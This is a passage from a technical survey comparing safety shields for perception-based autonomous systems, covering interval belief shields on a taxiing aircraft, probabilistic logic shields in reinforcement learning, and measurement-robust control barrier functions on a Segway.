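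Separate calibration works only if the network's error rates within each state stay the same. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) argue in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that changing the controller doesn't affect these rates. They use the rates to build a shield with memory, and compare it with other shields on the taxiing task. Their assumption about the controller is only approximate when a state covers a range of positions, since a new controller may keep the aircraft in a different part of the range. A change in the surroundings can alter the rates much more. If all the calibration images show a taxiway at noon, neither separate calibration nor more simulated driving at noon will account for the errors TaxiNet makes in early-morning light.

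## The same taxiing task with a memory of past observations

The conformal shield on the taxiing aircraft ignores earlier camera images. Scarbro and Mangal give the shield a memory. Like the grid-world shields, theirs combines each new reading with earlier readings and actions, but it also accounts for how often the network makes each mistake. It therefore works with beliefs instead of belief supports, so a state with a probability of one in ten thousand counts less than a state with a probability of one half.

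The accuracy of a belief depends on the perception model behind it, which engineers have to estimate from a limited number of labeled images. Scarbro and Mangal compute a range for each error rate instead of a single best estimate. The shield then tracks every belief that those ranges allow and evaluates each action under the least favorable one.

### From counted mistakes to intervals

The error rates for the taxiing task come from the TaxiNet images that Păsăreanu and colleagues analyzed. The aircraft was turned right in 1,972 of those images. The network classified 1,017 of them correctly, 744 as "straight ahead" and 211 as "turned left", so the estimated probability of a correct reading when the aircraft is turned right is 1,017/1,972, or 0.516.

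Another set of images would have given a slightly different number. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true rate with at least the chosen confidence, whatever the sample size. At 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.54.

The method also allows for mistakes that never appeared in the data. The network never chose "turned right" for any of 2,101 images of an aircraft turned left, but the 95% interval for that mistake still runs from 0 to about 0.18%. With only 20 images and no such mistake, the interval would run from 0 to about 17%, so the shield is more cautious about states with little data.

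The shield's guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. The taxiing model has 16 states (the 15 from the conformal experiment plus one for failure) and 16 possible readings, which makes 256 intervals. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, so if each is wrong with probability at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, all of them are correct with probability at least 95%. At that stricter level, the interval for recognizing a right turn widens to about 0.47 to 0.56.

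Other researchers had used interval-valued perception models to verify systems before deployment. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) makes each interval wide enough to cover how detection rates vary within a group of similar states. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals account only for sampling error, so they may be too narrow if the network performs much better at one end of a state's range of positions than at the other.

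### Updating a range of beliefs

After each action and reading, the shield updates its beliefs in four steps. The first three are the ordinary belief update, applied to every earlier belief in the range:

1. **Predict.** Compute the probability y of each state after the action.
2. **Weigh by the observation.** Multiply y by the chance w that the state produces the reading. Here w can be any value in its interval.
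3. **Normalize.** Divide the results by their sum.
4. **Enclose.** For each state, find the lowest and highest probability that any allowed combination of earlier belief and error rates can produce. These bounds describe the new set of beliefs, called the belief envelope.

For each action, the shield identifies the states in which a shield with perfect perception would allow that action. It then computes the lowest total probability that any belief in the envelope assigns to those states. If this probability is at least the threshold β, the shield allows the action.

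Tracking the exact set of beliefs would be too slow. The prediction step is easy because it turns one flat-sided set into another, but weighing and normalizing can produce a set with dents, which is much harder to describe. The number of corners also grows quickly, since each corner can combine with the upper or lower end of the interval for every state. With 16 states, a single starting belief could lead to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations after one reading and more than four billion after two.

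Scarbro and Mangal find the bounds with linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly. The weighing step isn't linear because it multiplies two unknown numbers, so they replace the product with four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. For example, if y is between 0.4 and 0.6 and w is between 0.7 and 0.9, the true product at the midpoints, y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, is 0.40, and the inequalities allow anything from 0.39 to 0.41. The division in the third step needs no approximation, because rescaling the variables turns it into a linear constraint without changing the answer.

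Bounding each state's probability separately adds more slack, because the bounds don't capture how the probabilities depend on each other. The method also allows the error rates to change within their intervals at every step, although a real network may have fixed rates. All of this makes the envelope larger than the exact set, so the shield may block actions unnecessarily, but the envelope still contains every belief that the intervals allow.

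In 200 simulated taxiing runs, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope's worst-case score for each action with the lowest score among the beliefs they sampled. The envelope's score was 0.048 lower on average, or 0.063 lower when the sampled beliefs used the same error rates throughout a run. Sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so the envelope may be tighter than these figures suggest. Still, a difference of 0.05 matters when the threshold is 0.90 or 0.95.

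### Two states and one reading

Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with a system that stays in either state 1 or state 2. The probability of state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. A reading then arrives whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2.

The new probability of state 1 is lowest when the earlier belief and both error rates are as unfavorable to it as possible:

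(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

It is highest in the opposite case:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. Its worst-case probability of being safe is 7/13, so the shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would get about 0.73 and allow the action at both thresholds. A support-based shield would block it at any threshold, because state 2 is still possible.

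If the same reading arrives again, the lower bound rises to 0.67, and the shield now allows the action at β = 0.6. At β = 0.95, the shield allows it only after six matching readings in total.

Accumulating evidence this way assumes that, in a given state, a mistake on one image doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the next. A lasting cause, such as the aircraft's shadow, violates this assumption, and the shield would then count each repeated mistake as new evidence.

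### What the threshold guarantees over a whole run

The guarantee for a whole run also depends on γ, the minimum probability that the system stays in a chosen set of safe states after an action that a shield with perfect perception would allow. At each step, the allowed action is of this kind with probability at least β, and it then keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. Over H steps, this gives

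probability of staying safe ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

The bound holds with the confidence that engineers chose for the full set of intervals, such as 95%. At that level, one in 20 datasets might produce intervals that miss a true error rate, and the bound could then be wrong for every run. The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that the shield always has an action to allow.

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the bound is 0.95²⁰, so the shield guarantees only that at least about 36% of 20-step runs stay safe. In simulation, 66% of taxiing runs at this threshold avoided failure, and 73% did when the error rates were chosen to cause failures. Guaranteeing 95% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.9974. In the two-state example, the shield would then need twelve matching readings before it allowed the action.

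### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on the taxiing task and three others.

| Task | What the shield must prevent | States | Possible readings | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Leaving the taxiway or turning too far | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | Entering an obstacle's cell on a grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Letting a pole on a moving cart tip too far, or the cart move too far | 82 | 82 | 15 |
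| Refuel | Hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

Obstacle and Refuel are new versions of the grid-world tasks, with artificial noise in the readings. In the original Refuel, a trained controller avoided almost every failure without help, so the researchers hid whether the robot had crashed and whether it had any fuel left.

They compared five shields:

- The **current-reading** shield has no memory. For each reading, it starts from equal probabilities for all states and applies the estimated error rates.
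- The **single-belief** shield keeps one belief and updates it with the estimated error rates.
- The **envelope** shield uses intervals and linear programs, as described above.
- The **sampling** shield keeps up to 500 beliefs, which it updates with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. It can miss the worst belief and so has no guarantee.
- The **support-based** shield is the one from Carr and colleagues' grid-world tests.

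The controller was a neural network trained without a shield. When a shield blocked the controller's choice, a random allowed action replaced it. In all four models γ is 1, so a failure could happen only if the shield allowed an action that was unsafe in the true state.

The researchers simulated 200 runs for each setting, each with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. They tried nine values of the threshold β, from 0.50 to 0.95, for every shield except the support-based one, which has no threshold. The table below shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

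| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reading | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single-belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too many supports |

A shield can have a low failure rate because it gets stuck, as in the conformal experiment. The next table gives the percentage of runs that each shield completed safely, at the threshold that maximized this percentage.

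| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reading | 36 | 9.5 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Single-belief | 63 | 42 | 98.5 | 62 |
| Envelope | 53 | 31 | – | – |
| Sampling | 60 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 18.5 |
| Support-based | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | – |

The comparison includes no unshielded controller, so it doesn't show how many failures each shield prevented.

### How much memory and intervals help

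Memory made a large difference on TaxiNet. At the threshold where it completed the most runs, the current-reading shield completed 36% and failed in the other 64%. The single-belief shield completed 63% and failed in 36%. TaxiNet has as many readings as states, but they are so unreliable that one image often leaves several plausible states that require different steering.

Adding intervals to the memory reduced failures further, from 35.5% to 25.5%, but increased stuck runs from 15.5% to 21.5%. The researchers also searched the intervals for a fixed set of error rates that caused as many failures as possible. They optimized these rates against the envelope shield and reused them for the others. The envelope shield still failed less often than the single-belief shield (27% of runs against 37.5%), but it got stuck more often (34.5% against 14%).

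The evidence for this advantage is modest. The researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, which favors settings that happened to do well. With the envelope shield, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 increased failures from 25.5% to 34%, although a stricter threshold should normally reduce them. In a separate test with intervals of different widths and the unfavorable error rates, the lowest failure rates at β = 0.9 were 27% for the envelope shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. At those settings, the single-belief shield completed 70% of its runs and the envelope shield 53.5%. An operator who can stop the aircraft safely whenever the shield gets stuck may prefer the envelope shield, but otherwise there are good reasons to choose the single-belief shield.

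On TaxiNet, the support-based shield got stuck in 91% of runs and failed in the rest. The network confuses so many states that no belief support is winning. The researchers computed the shield from estimated error rates, which assign zero probability to any mistake that never appeared in the data. The simulated network could still make such mistakes, which may explain some of the failures.

In Obstacle, each of the three readings fits many cells that require different moves. Without a memory of past readings, the robot could hardly move safely, and at its strictest setting the current-reading shield got stuck in 99% of runs. The support-based shield, which has a memory but can't discount unlikely states, also got stuck in 99% of runs. The envelope shield had about a third as many failures as the single-belief shield, but at that threshold it completed only 14% of its runs, while the single-belief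 shield completed 31.5%.

In CartPole, the readings usually identify the state well, so every shield that the researchers could run completed almost all its runs, and the simplest one was sufficient.

The current-reading shield did better on Refuel, completing 97% of runs at β = 0.5 and failing in 3%. At the same threshold, the single-belief shield failed in only 0.5% of runs but got stuck in 37.5%. The robot has to infer its fuel level from its past moves, and a shield that tracks this uncertainty may leave it with no action that counts as safe enough. The current-reading shield ignores the history and lets the robot continue, which works well if the controller is already competent and a 3% failure rate is acceptable.

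### Where computation gives out

On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield took 9.4 microseconds per decision on average, the sampling shield 21 milliseconds and the envelope shield 83 milliseconds. The envelope shield could therefore make about 12 decisions per second, which may be enough for a slowly taxiing aircraft.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. After each reading, the envelope shield solves at least two linear programs per state, and each program has four or five variables per state. TaxiNet needs at least 32 programs with up to 80 variables each. CartPole, with 82 states, needs at least 164 programs with more than 300 variables each, which the researchers found impractical. Refuel would need at least 688 programs with more than 1,300 variables each.

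The support-based shield does its heavy computation in advance and then takes only microseconds per decision. On Refuel, that advance computation could not finish because the hidden fuel level and crashes produced too many possible supports. The sampling shield did run on Refuel, at 384 milliseconds per decision, but got stuck in most runs.

### Against the conformal shield

To compare the belief-based shields with the conformal shield, Scarbro and Mangal switched to the taxiing network that Scarbro and colleagues had evaluated in simulation, but kept the taxiing model and the controller. The belief-based shields used the network's best guesses, and the conformal shield used its sets of predicted states. The results below are again for randomly drawn error rates.

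| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Confidence 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | Confidence 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Sampling | β = 0.70 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Single-belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The conformal shield had the fewest failures, but only at a confidence that left it stuck in most runs. At a confidence of 0.95 it never got stuck, but three quarters of its runs failed. The envelope shield completed slightly fewer runs than the conformal shield at 0.95, with less than half as many failures.

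Memory probably accounts for much of the difference, because a belief-based shield can use earlier images and actions to nearly rule out a state that the latest image alone does not exclude. But the belief-based shields also use probabilities, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The conformal shield still has the advantage of not needing a perception model. The test didn't measure how either approach performs when the distribution of images changes.

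### When the error rates change

Unlike the conformal shield's calibration, the intervals don't depend on how often the aircraft visits each state. A change in the surroundings can still alter the error rates within a state, but Scarbro and Mangal argue that the intervals offer some protection against this too, because they allow the rates to differ from the estimates.

That protection is small when the dataset is large. The width of a Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the number of images and the confidence level, not on how much the weather or light may change. Collecting more images under the same conditions narrows the intervals, so a smaller change in conditions can push the true rates outside them.

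Lighting affects TaxiNet much more than the intervals allow for. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) took the Boeing images that Păsăreanu and colleagues had used and separated the bright ones from the dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centerline and pointing straight ahead, the network was right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for a left turn in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and made that mistake in 621.

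Watson and colleagues calculated the risk that an unshielded aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 40 steps. They assumed at least a 90% chance that it started on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. The worst-case risk was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. When they used error rates calculated from all the images together, it was 31%, which is far from the risk in either condition. Pooling the images this way amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one image to the next.

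Scarbro and Mangal took their TaxiNet intervals from the combined data. On an aircraft taxiing in the dark, the shield would use intervals that exclude many of the true error rates, and its guarantee would no longer apply. Engineers could compute separate intervals for bright and dark conditions, but the shield would then depend on recognizing the condition correctly. Intervals wide enough for both conditions would remove that dependence but make the shield block many more actions.

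*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a system before it enters a new environment. Engineers collect labeled data there and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The median of these probabilities across all states is the system's score.

Peper and colleagues tested the score on a simulated agent that moves toward a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. The score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four datasets from the original environment. It was zero in ten environments where a constant offset distorted the estimates, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. These offsets were all large. The researchers left out smaller ones because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model,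 so the test doesn't show whether the score detects a gradual change.

The median score may also stay high when the error rates change in fewer than half of the states, even if those are the states closest to the edge of the taxiway. Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest score among the states instead, but found it unreliable because some states had too little data.

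## Learning agents that weigh actions by the chance they are safe

The belief-based shields on the taxiing aircraft computed the probability that each action was safe and blocked those below a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) proposed a soft shield, which uses this probability directly to make risky actions less likely, rather than blocking them as a hard shield does.

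### From detections to action probabilities

The shield combines three inputs:

- **The policy** gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent would choose action a in state s.
- **The detectors**, which are neural networks, report probabilities for simple facts, such as "obstacle ahead, 0.4".
- **The rules**, which engineers write, state what makes an action unsafe, such as accelerating toward an obstacle.

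A program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities, then calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe. It does this by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts in which the action breaks no rule. The new policy π⁺ is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

where P_π(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy, Σ π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a). Actions that are safer than this average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

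Suppose a car's detector reports an obstacle with probability 0.4, so that accelerating is safe with probability 0.6. Braking is always safe.

| Action | Original probability | Chance it is safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.72 = 0.583 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.72 = 0.417 |

The chance of an unsafe step falls from 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to 0.583 × 0.4 = 0.233.

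The rules can also include probabilities. In an example from AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), the detector gives an 80% probability that there is an obstacle, and accelerating toward one causes a crash with probability 0.9. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.24.

Unlike a belief-based shield, this shield doesn't require a full model of how the surroundings change. But without such a model, it can't combine the latest sensor reading with earlier ones.

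### What a soft shield gives up

In the example, a hard shield with a 5% risk threshold would block acceleration, and the risk would drop to zero. Such a shield keeps the risk of each step below its threshold whatever the policy prefers, provided the probabilities are right and at least one action meets the threshold. The soft shield guarantees only that the new policy is at least as safe as the original.

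The proof also shows that the new policy's safety exceeds the old one's by the variance of P(safe | s, a) under the original policy, divided by its average. In the example, that is 0.0336 / 0.72, or about 0.047. The improvement is therefore small when the agent nearly always picks the same action, and zero when it always does. If the original policy had accelerated with probability 0.99, the shield would have lowered this only to 0.983, leaving a 39% risk.

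Over ten independent decisions of this kind, the car has a 93% chance of at least one unsafe step, compared with 96% without the shield.

In return, the agent gets stuck only if every action it might choose has zero chance of being safe. A false alarm also disrupts it less. If the detector reports 0.4 when the true probability is 0.05, the soft shield makes the car accelerate somewhat less often, while the hard shield stops it from accelerating at all.

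### Training through the shield

Yang and colleagues designed the shield for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a neural network's parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. To determine which way to move each parameter, the algorithm needs the derivative of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to that parameter.

When a hard shield rejects actions until the agent proposes a safe one, the actions taken come from the shielded policy, but the usual update treats them as if they came from the unshielded one. The agent may therefore settle on an inferior policy, even if the shield always judges safety correctly. The soft shield is differentiable (the shielded probabilities change smoothly with the network's outputs), so the algorithm can calculate the derivative for the shielded policy itself. The formula also includes the safety of every available action, so the agent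 can learn that accelerating is dangerous without trying it.

Reward can still reinforce a risky action that gets through the shield, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), multiplied by a weight α. The penalty is zero for a completely safe policy and about 0.27 for the shielded car in the example. When the researchers raised α from 1 to 5, returns fell and violations rose in all six test settings.

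They prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, which an unreliable detector can't provide.

### The 2023 experiments

The original tests used three simple games, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid without stepping into stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the car must follow a track without driving onto the grass.

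Yang and colleagues compared their soft-shielded agent with an unshielded agent trained with the algorithm PPO, an agent with a hard shield called VSRL, and a variant of VSRL that occasionally lets any action through. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment five times. The detectors were image networks trained beforehand and then left unchanged. The soft shield used the detectors' probabilities directly, while the hard shields rounded them to "yes" or "no".

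The table gives the average return followed by total violations during training, both rescaled separately for each game.

| Game | No shield | Hard shield | Hard shield with exceptions | Soft shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Pacman, easier | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
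| Pacman, harder | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Car Racing, harder | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.17 |
| Average | 0.64 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.33 |

The soft shield had the fewest violations on average and the highest return, but its agents still broke the rules often, especially in Pacman. Its largest advantage was in Car Racing, where the detectors picked up nearby grass but not the car's speed, so a car could slide onto the grass even if every action had looked safe. In the easier version, the hard shield did worse than no shield.

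These results provide little evidence about noisy sensing, because the detectors were more than 99% accurate on 100 test images. The soft shield's advantage was also about as large when the researchers gave both shields perfect readings (0.34 against 0.58 for violations), so it probably came mostly from how the agent trained.

Later work has also weakened the case for soft reweighting. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 puzzle tasks, including Sudoku with handwritten digits. Their method learns to interpret the board, picks the most likely interpretation, and removes every action that would break a rule if that interpretation is correct. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions, so policy-gradient training still works. With these hard masks, 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes contained a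 violation, compared with 5.9% to 98.2% for the 2023 method. One illegal move is enough for an episode to count as a violation, so a small risk per move can produce a high rate.

Hard masks suit a puzzle because its rules are exact and its board stays still. For the car in the first example, the most likely interpretation is "no obstacle", so a mask based on it would not reduce the 28% risk.

### Shielding actions that last many steps

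The 2023 shield can look several steps ahead, but the computation grows quickly. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. At four steps, the compiled program was more than 3,000 times as large as at one step, and evaluating it took 27 seconds instead of 0.01.

A November 2026 extension avoids most of this computation. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the same reweighting to options, which are actions that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection". Along one possible route, the safety of an option o is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps. The shield uses the average over all the routes the option might take:

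P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here s′ is the next state, e(s′) is the probability that the option ends there, and E is the average over possible actions and next states. A neural network called a critic learns this quantity. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate toward the value the formula gives for the observed transition, so the method needs no model of the surroundings.

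The researchers tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city in which pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger map, agents with the one-step soft shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Agents with option shields did learn to reach it. They had 87% fewer violations than unshielded agents with the same options when the critic learned at the same time as the agent, and almost none when the critic was trained in advance.

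On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 to simulate inertia. Here agents with the one-step shield also reached the goal. Compared with that shield, option shields reduced violations by 75% when the critic learned during training and by 98% when the critic was trained in advance. The 75% figure is more cautious because gathering data to train a critic in advance may require unsafe driving.

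These tests used noise-free sensor readings and correct rules. With real detectors, small errors could matter more for options than for single steps. If a detector reports a 1% chance of an obstacle at every step of an empty road, a 40-step option gets a safety probability of only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The critic would also learn the detector's mistakes, because it learns from the shield's probabilities instead of from crashes.

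### Several agents with soft shields

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) give each agent in a group its own shield. They prove that each agent's policy becomes at least as safe as before, as measured by its own shield, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular step is safe. "Safe" here can also mean following a social norm.

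In the game Stag-Hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but either can take a smaller, certain reward by hunting a hare. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned about 2 points per round, while agents whose shields ruled out hares earned 5. Because the shield left only one action, this result doesn't show that soft reweighting helps. In a public-goods game with five players, shielding some of them also made the others more cooperative, especially when the agents shared neural-network parameters.

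### When the detector is wrong

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 should be real. The soft shield's safety guarantee depends on calibration because the shield treats the reported probabilities as the true ones.

Suppose the car's detector reports an obstacle with probability 0.05 when the true probability is 0.4. The shield now treats acceleration as 95% safe, and the car accelerates with probability 0.665 / 0.965 = 0.689. The shield calculates a risk of 3.4% for the step, but the true risk is 27.6%, almost the same as the 28% without a shield. The hard shield with a 5% threshold also fails because it lets the car accelerate with the original probability of 0.7.

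A miscalibrated detector can make a soft shield harmful. Suppose an agent turns left or right with equal probability. The true risk is 40% on the left and 20% on the right, but the detector reports 5% on the left and 20% on the right. The shield makes the agent turn left more often, which raises the overall true risk from 30% to 30.9%.

The error affects training too. In the car example, the safety penalty drops from about 0.27 to 0.035, so training does much less to teach the agent to brake. Training the detector on the same penalty could make this worse, because reporting fewer obstacles would reduce the penalty without making the car safer. The 2023 experiments avoided this by keeping the detectors fixed.

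Calibration often fails when conditions change, according to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear-day data to choose a score threshold at which a camera detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A soft shield needs no such threshold, but if real objects get lower scores at night, it will intervene less when the danger is greater.

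Engineers can correct a detector's probabilities after training, but a correction fitted to normal conditions may fail in heavy rain or snow. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adjust the correction according to how closely the detector's internal features resemble those from its training data. This improved calibration in both normal and changed conditions. Scarbro and Mangal instead allow for a range of error rates.

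A shield that combines detector reports incorrectly can misjudge the chance that an action is safe, even if each detector is perfectly calibrated. ProbLog treats the reported facts as independent unless the rules specify a dependence. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that a model with this assumption can't represent uncertainty over certain combinations of facts.

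One rule in the Car Racing shield makes accelerating unsafe when there is grass on exactly one side of the car. Suppose there is, but the image doesn't show which side. The detectors correctly report a probability of 0.5 for each side. The shield treats these reports as independent, so it calculates a 50% chance of grass on exactly one side and rates acceleration as 50% safe, when it is certainly unsafe under the rule. Engineers can prevent this by adding a rule that links the two facts, but only if they anticipate the connection.

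## A Segway that estimates its position from a camera

The shields in the grid worlds and on the taxiing aircraft chose from a short list of actions. A Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance itself, accepts any motor torque between two limits. For a machine like this, engineers usually build a safety filter, which uses a formula to calculate the smallest change that makes the command safe. The formula needs the Segway's position, and an estimate from a camera can be wrong by tens of centimeters.

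### A limit on how fast the distance may shrink

The formula starts from a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a vehicle facing a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. Such a function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some command satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe region and always obeys the limit stays there.

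A vehicle moves on a straight line. Its position x is its distance from a wall in meters, and its command u is its velocity. It is safe when x is at least 0. With h = x and α(h) = h per second, the limit becomes u ≥ −x. The vehicle may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away but only at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, so it gets closer without ever touching the wall.

At each moment, the filter picks the command u that minimizes

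(u − u_c)², subject to the limit on h

where u_c is the controller's command. If the controller wants to approach at 1 m/s, the filter leaves the command alone until the vehicle is 1 m away and then slows it down gradually.

For most machines, the rate of change of h is a(x) + b(x)·u. The first term is the change that happens without any command, such as when a Segway tips over, and the second is the effect of the command u. The limit is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem hundreds of times per second.

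All of this assumes that the filter has the true value of x. If it has only an estimate x̂ that is 0.4 m too large, it still allows the vehicle to be moving at 0.4 m/s when it hits the wall. The proof then applies to the estimated position, which is still on the safe side of the wall at impact.

### A margin for the error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a stricter limit for a filter that knows only the estimate and a bound ε on its error. Ideally, the filter would check the command in every state within ε of the estimate, but that is hard to compute. They replaced this check with a simpler one that implies it:

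1. The command is safe if a(x) + b(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 in the true state x. The filter can calculate the left side only at the estimate x̂.
2. Each of the three terms has a Lipschitz constant, the most it can change per unit of change in the state. Call these constants L_a, L_b and L_α.
3. The true state is at most ε away, so the left side can be lower there by at most ε(L_a + L_α + L_b|u|).
4. The filter therefore requires

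a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_a + L_α + L_b|u|)

For the vehicle facing the wall, a is always 0 and b is always 1, so L_a and L_b are zero. L_α is 1, and the condition becomes

u ≥ −(x̂ − ε)

The vehicle must stop approaching the wall when its estimated distance is ε, and back away if the estimate drops below ε. With ε = 0.4 m, it stops between 0 and 0.8 m from the wall, depending on the actual error. A vehicle between two walls must keep an estimated distance of at least ε from both, so it needs at least 0.8 m of free space beyond its own width.

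The term L_b|u| matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. The uncertainty about that effect then grows with the size of the command, so a strong command is riskier than a weak one.

If the error bound is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues show that one exists if ε is smaller than at least one of two quantities:

- |b(x̂)| / L_b, in which case a strong enough command outweighs the uncertainty about its own effect.
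- (a(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L_a + L_α), in which case the machine is safe enough without any command.

This result assumes that commands can be as strong as necessary. The vehicle facing the wall can tolerate any error if it can reverse, but if it can only move forward or stop, no command satisfies the condition once the estimate falls below ε. The paper suggests letting the filter break the condition for a high penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

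The method also needs an error bound that holds in every safe state, while machine learning research more often measures average error. For one class of learning methods, Dean and colleagues use a bound in which one part shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of training images taken near the state, so halving that part takes four times as many images. They therefore recommend collecting the most images in states where the filter tolerates the least error.

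The filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt and rate of tilting within limits. The Segway learned to estimate its position and tilt from 800 labeled camera images. It left the safe region with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the new one, which assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above that bound, so the proof did not strictly cover the run.

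The theory also assumes that one image is enough to determine the state. This assumption fails when two stretches of corridor look the same, and a shield then needs memory like the grid-world robots had.

### The 2021 experiment

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues ran the first hardware test of the method. They drove a Segway toward a line it was not allowed to cross, 2 m from its starting area.

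To brake, a Segway must first lean back, which it does by briefly driving its wheels forward. A filter based only on the distance to the line may therefore intervene too late for the motors to stop the Segway in time. The researchers addressed this with a backup set, a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. In these states the Segway was close to upright and nearly still, and the backup controller was a simple balancing program.

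The filter works as follows:

1. It simulates what would happen if the balancing program took over now and ran for one second.
2. It treats the current state as safe if the simulated Segway never crosses the line and ends in the backup set.
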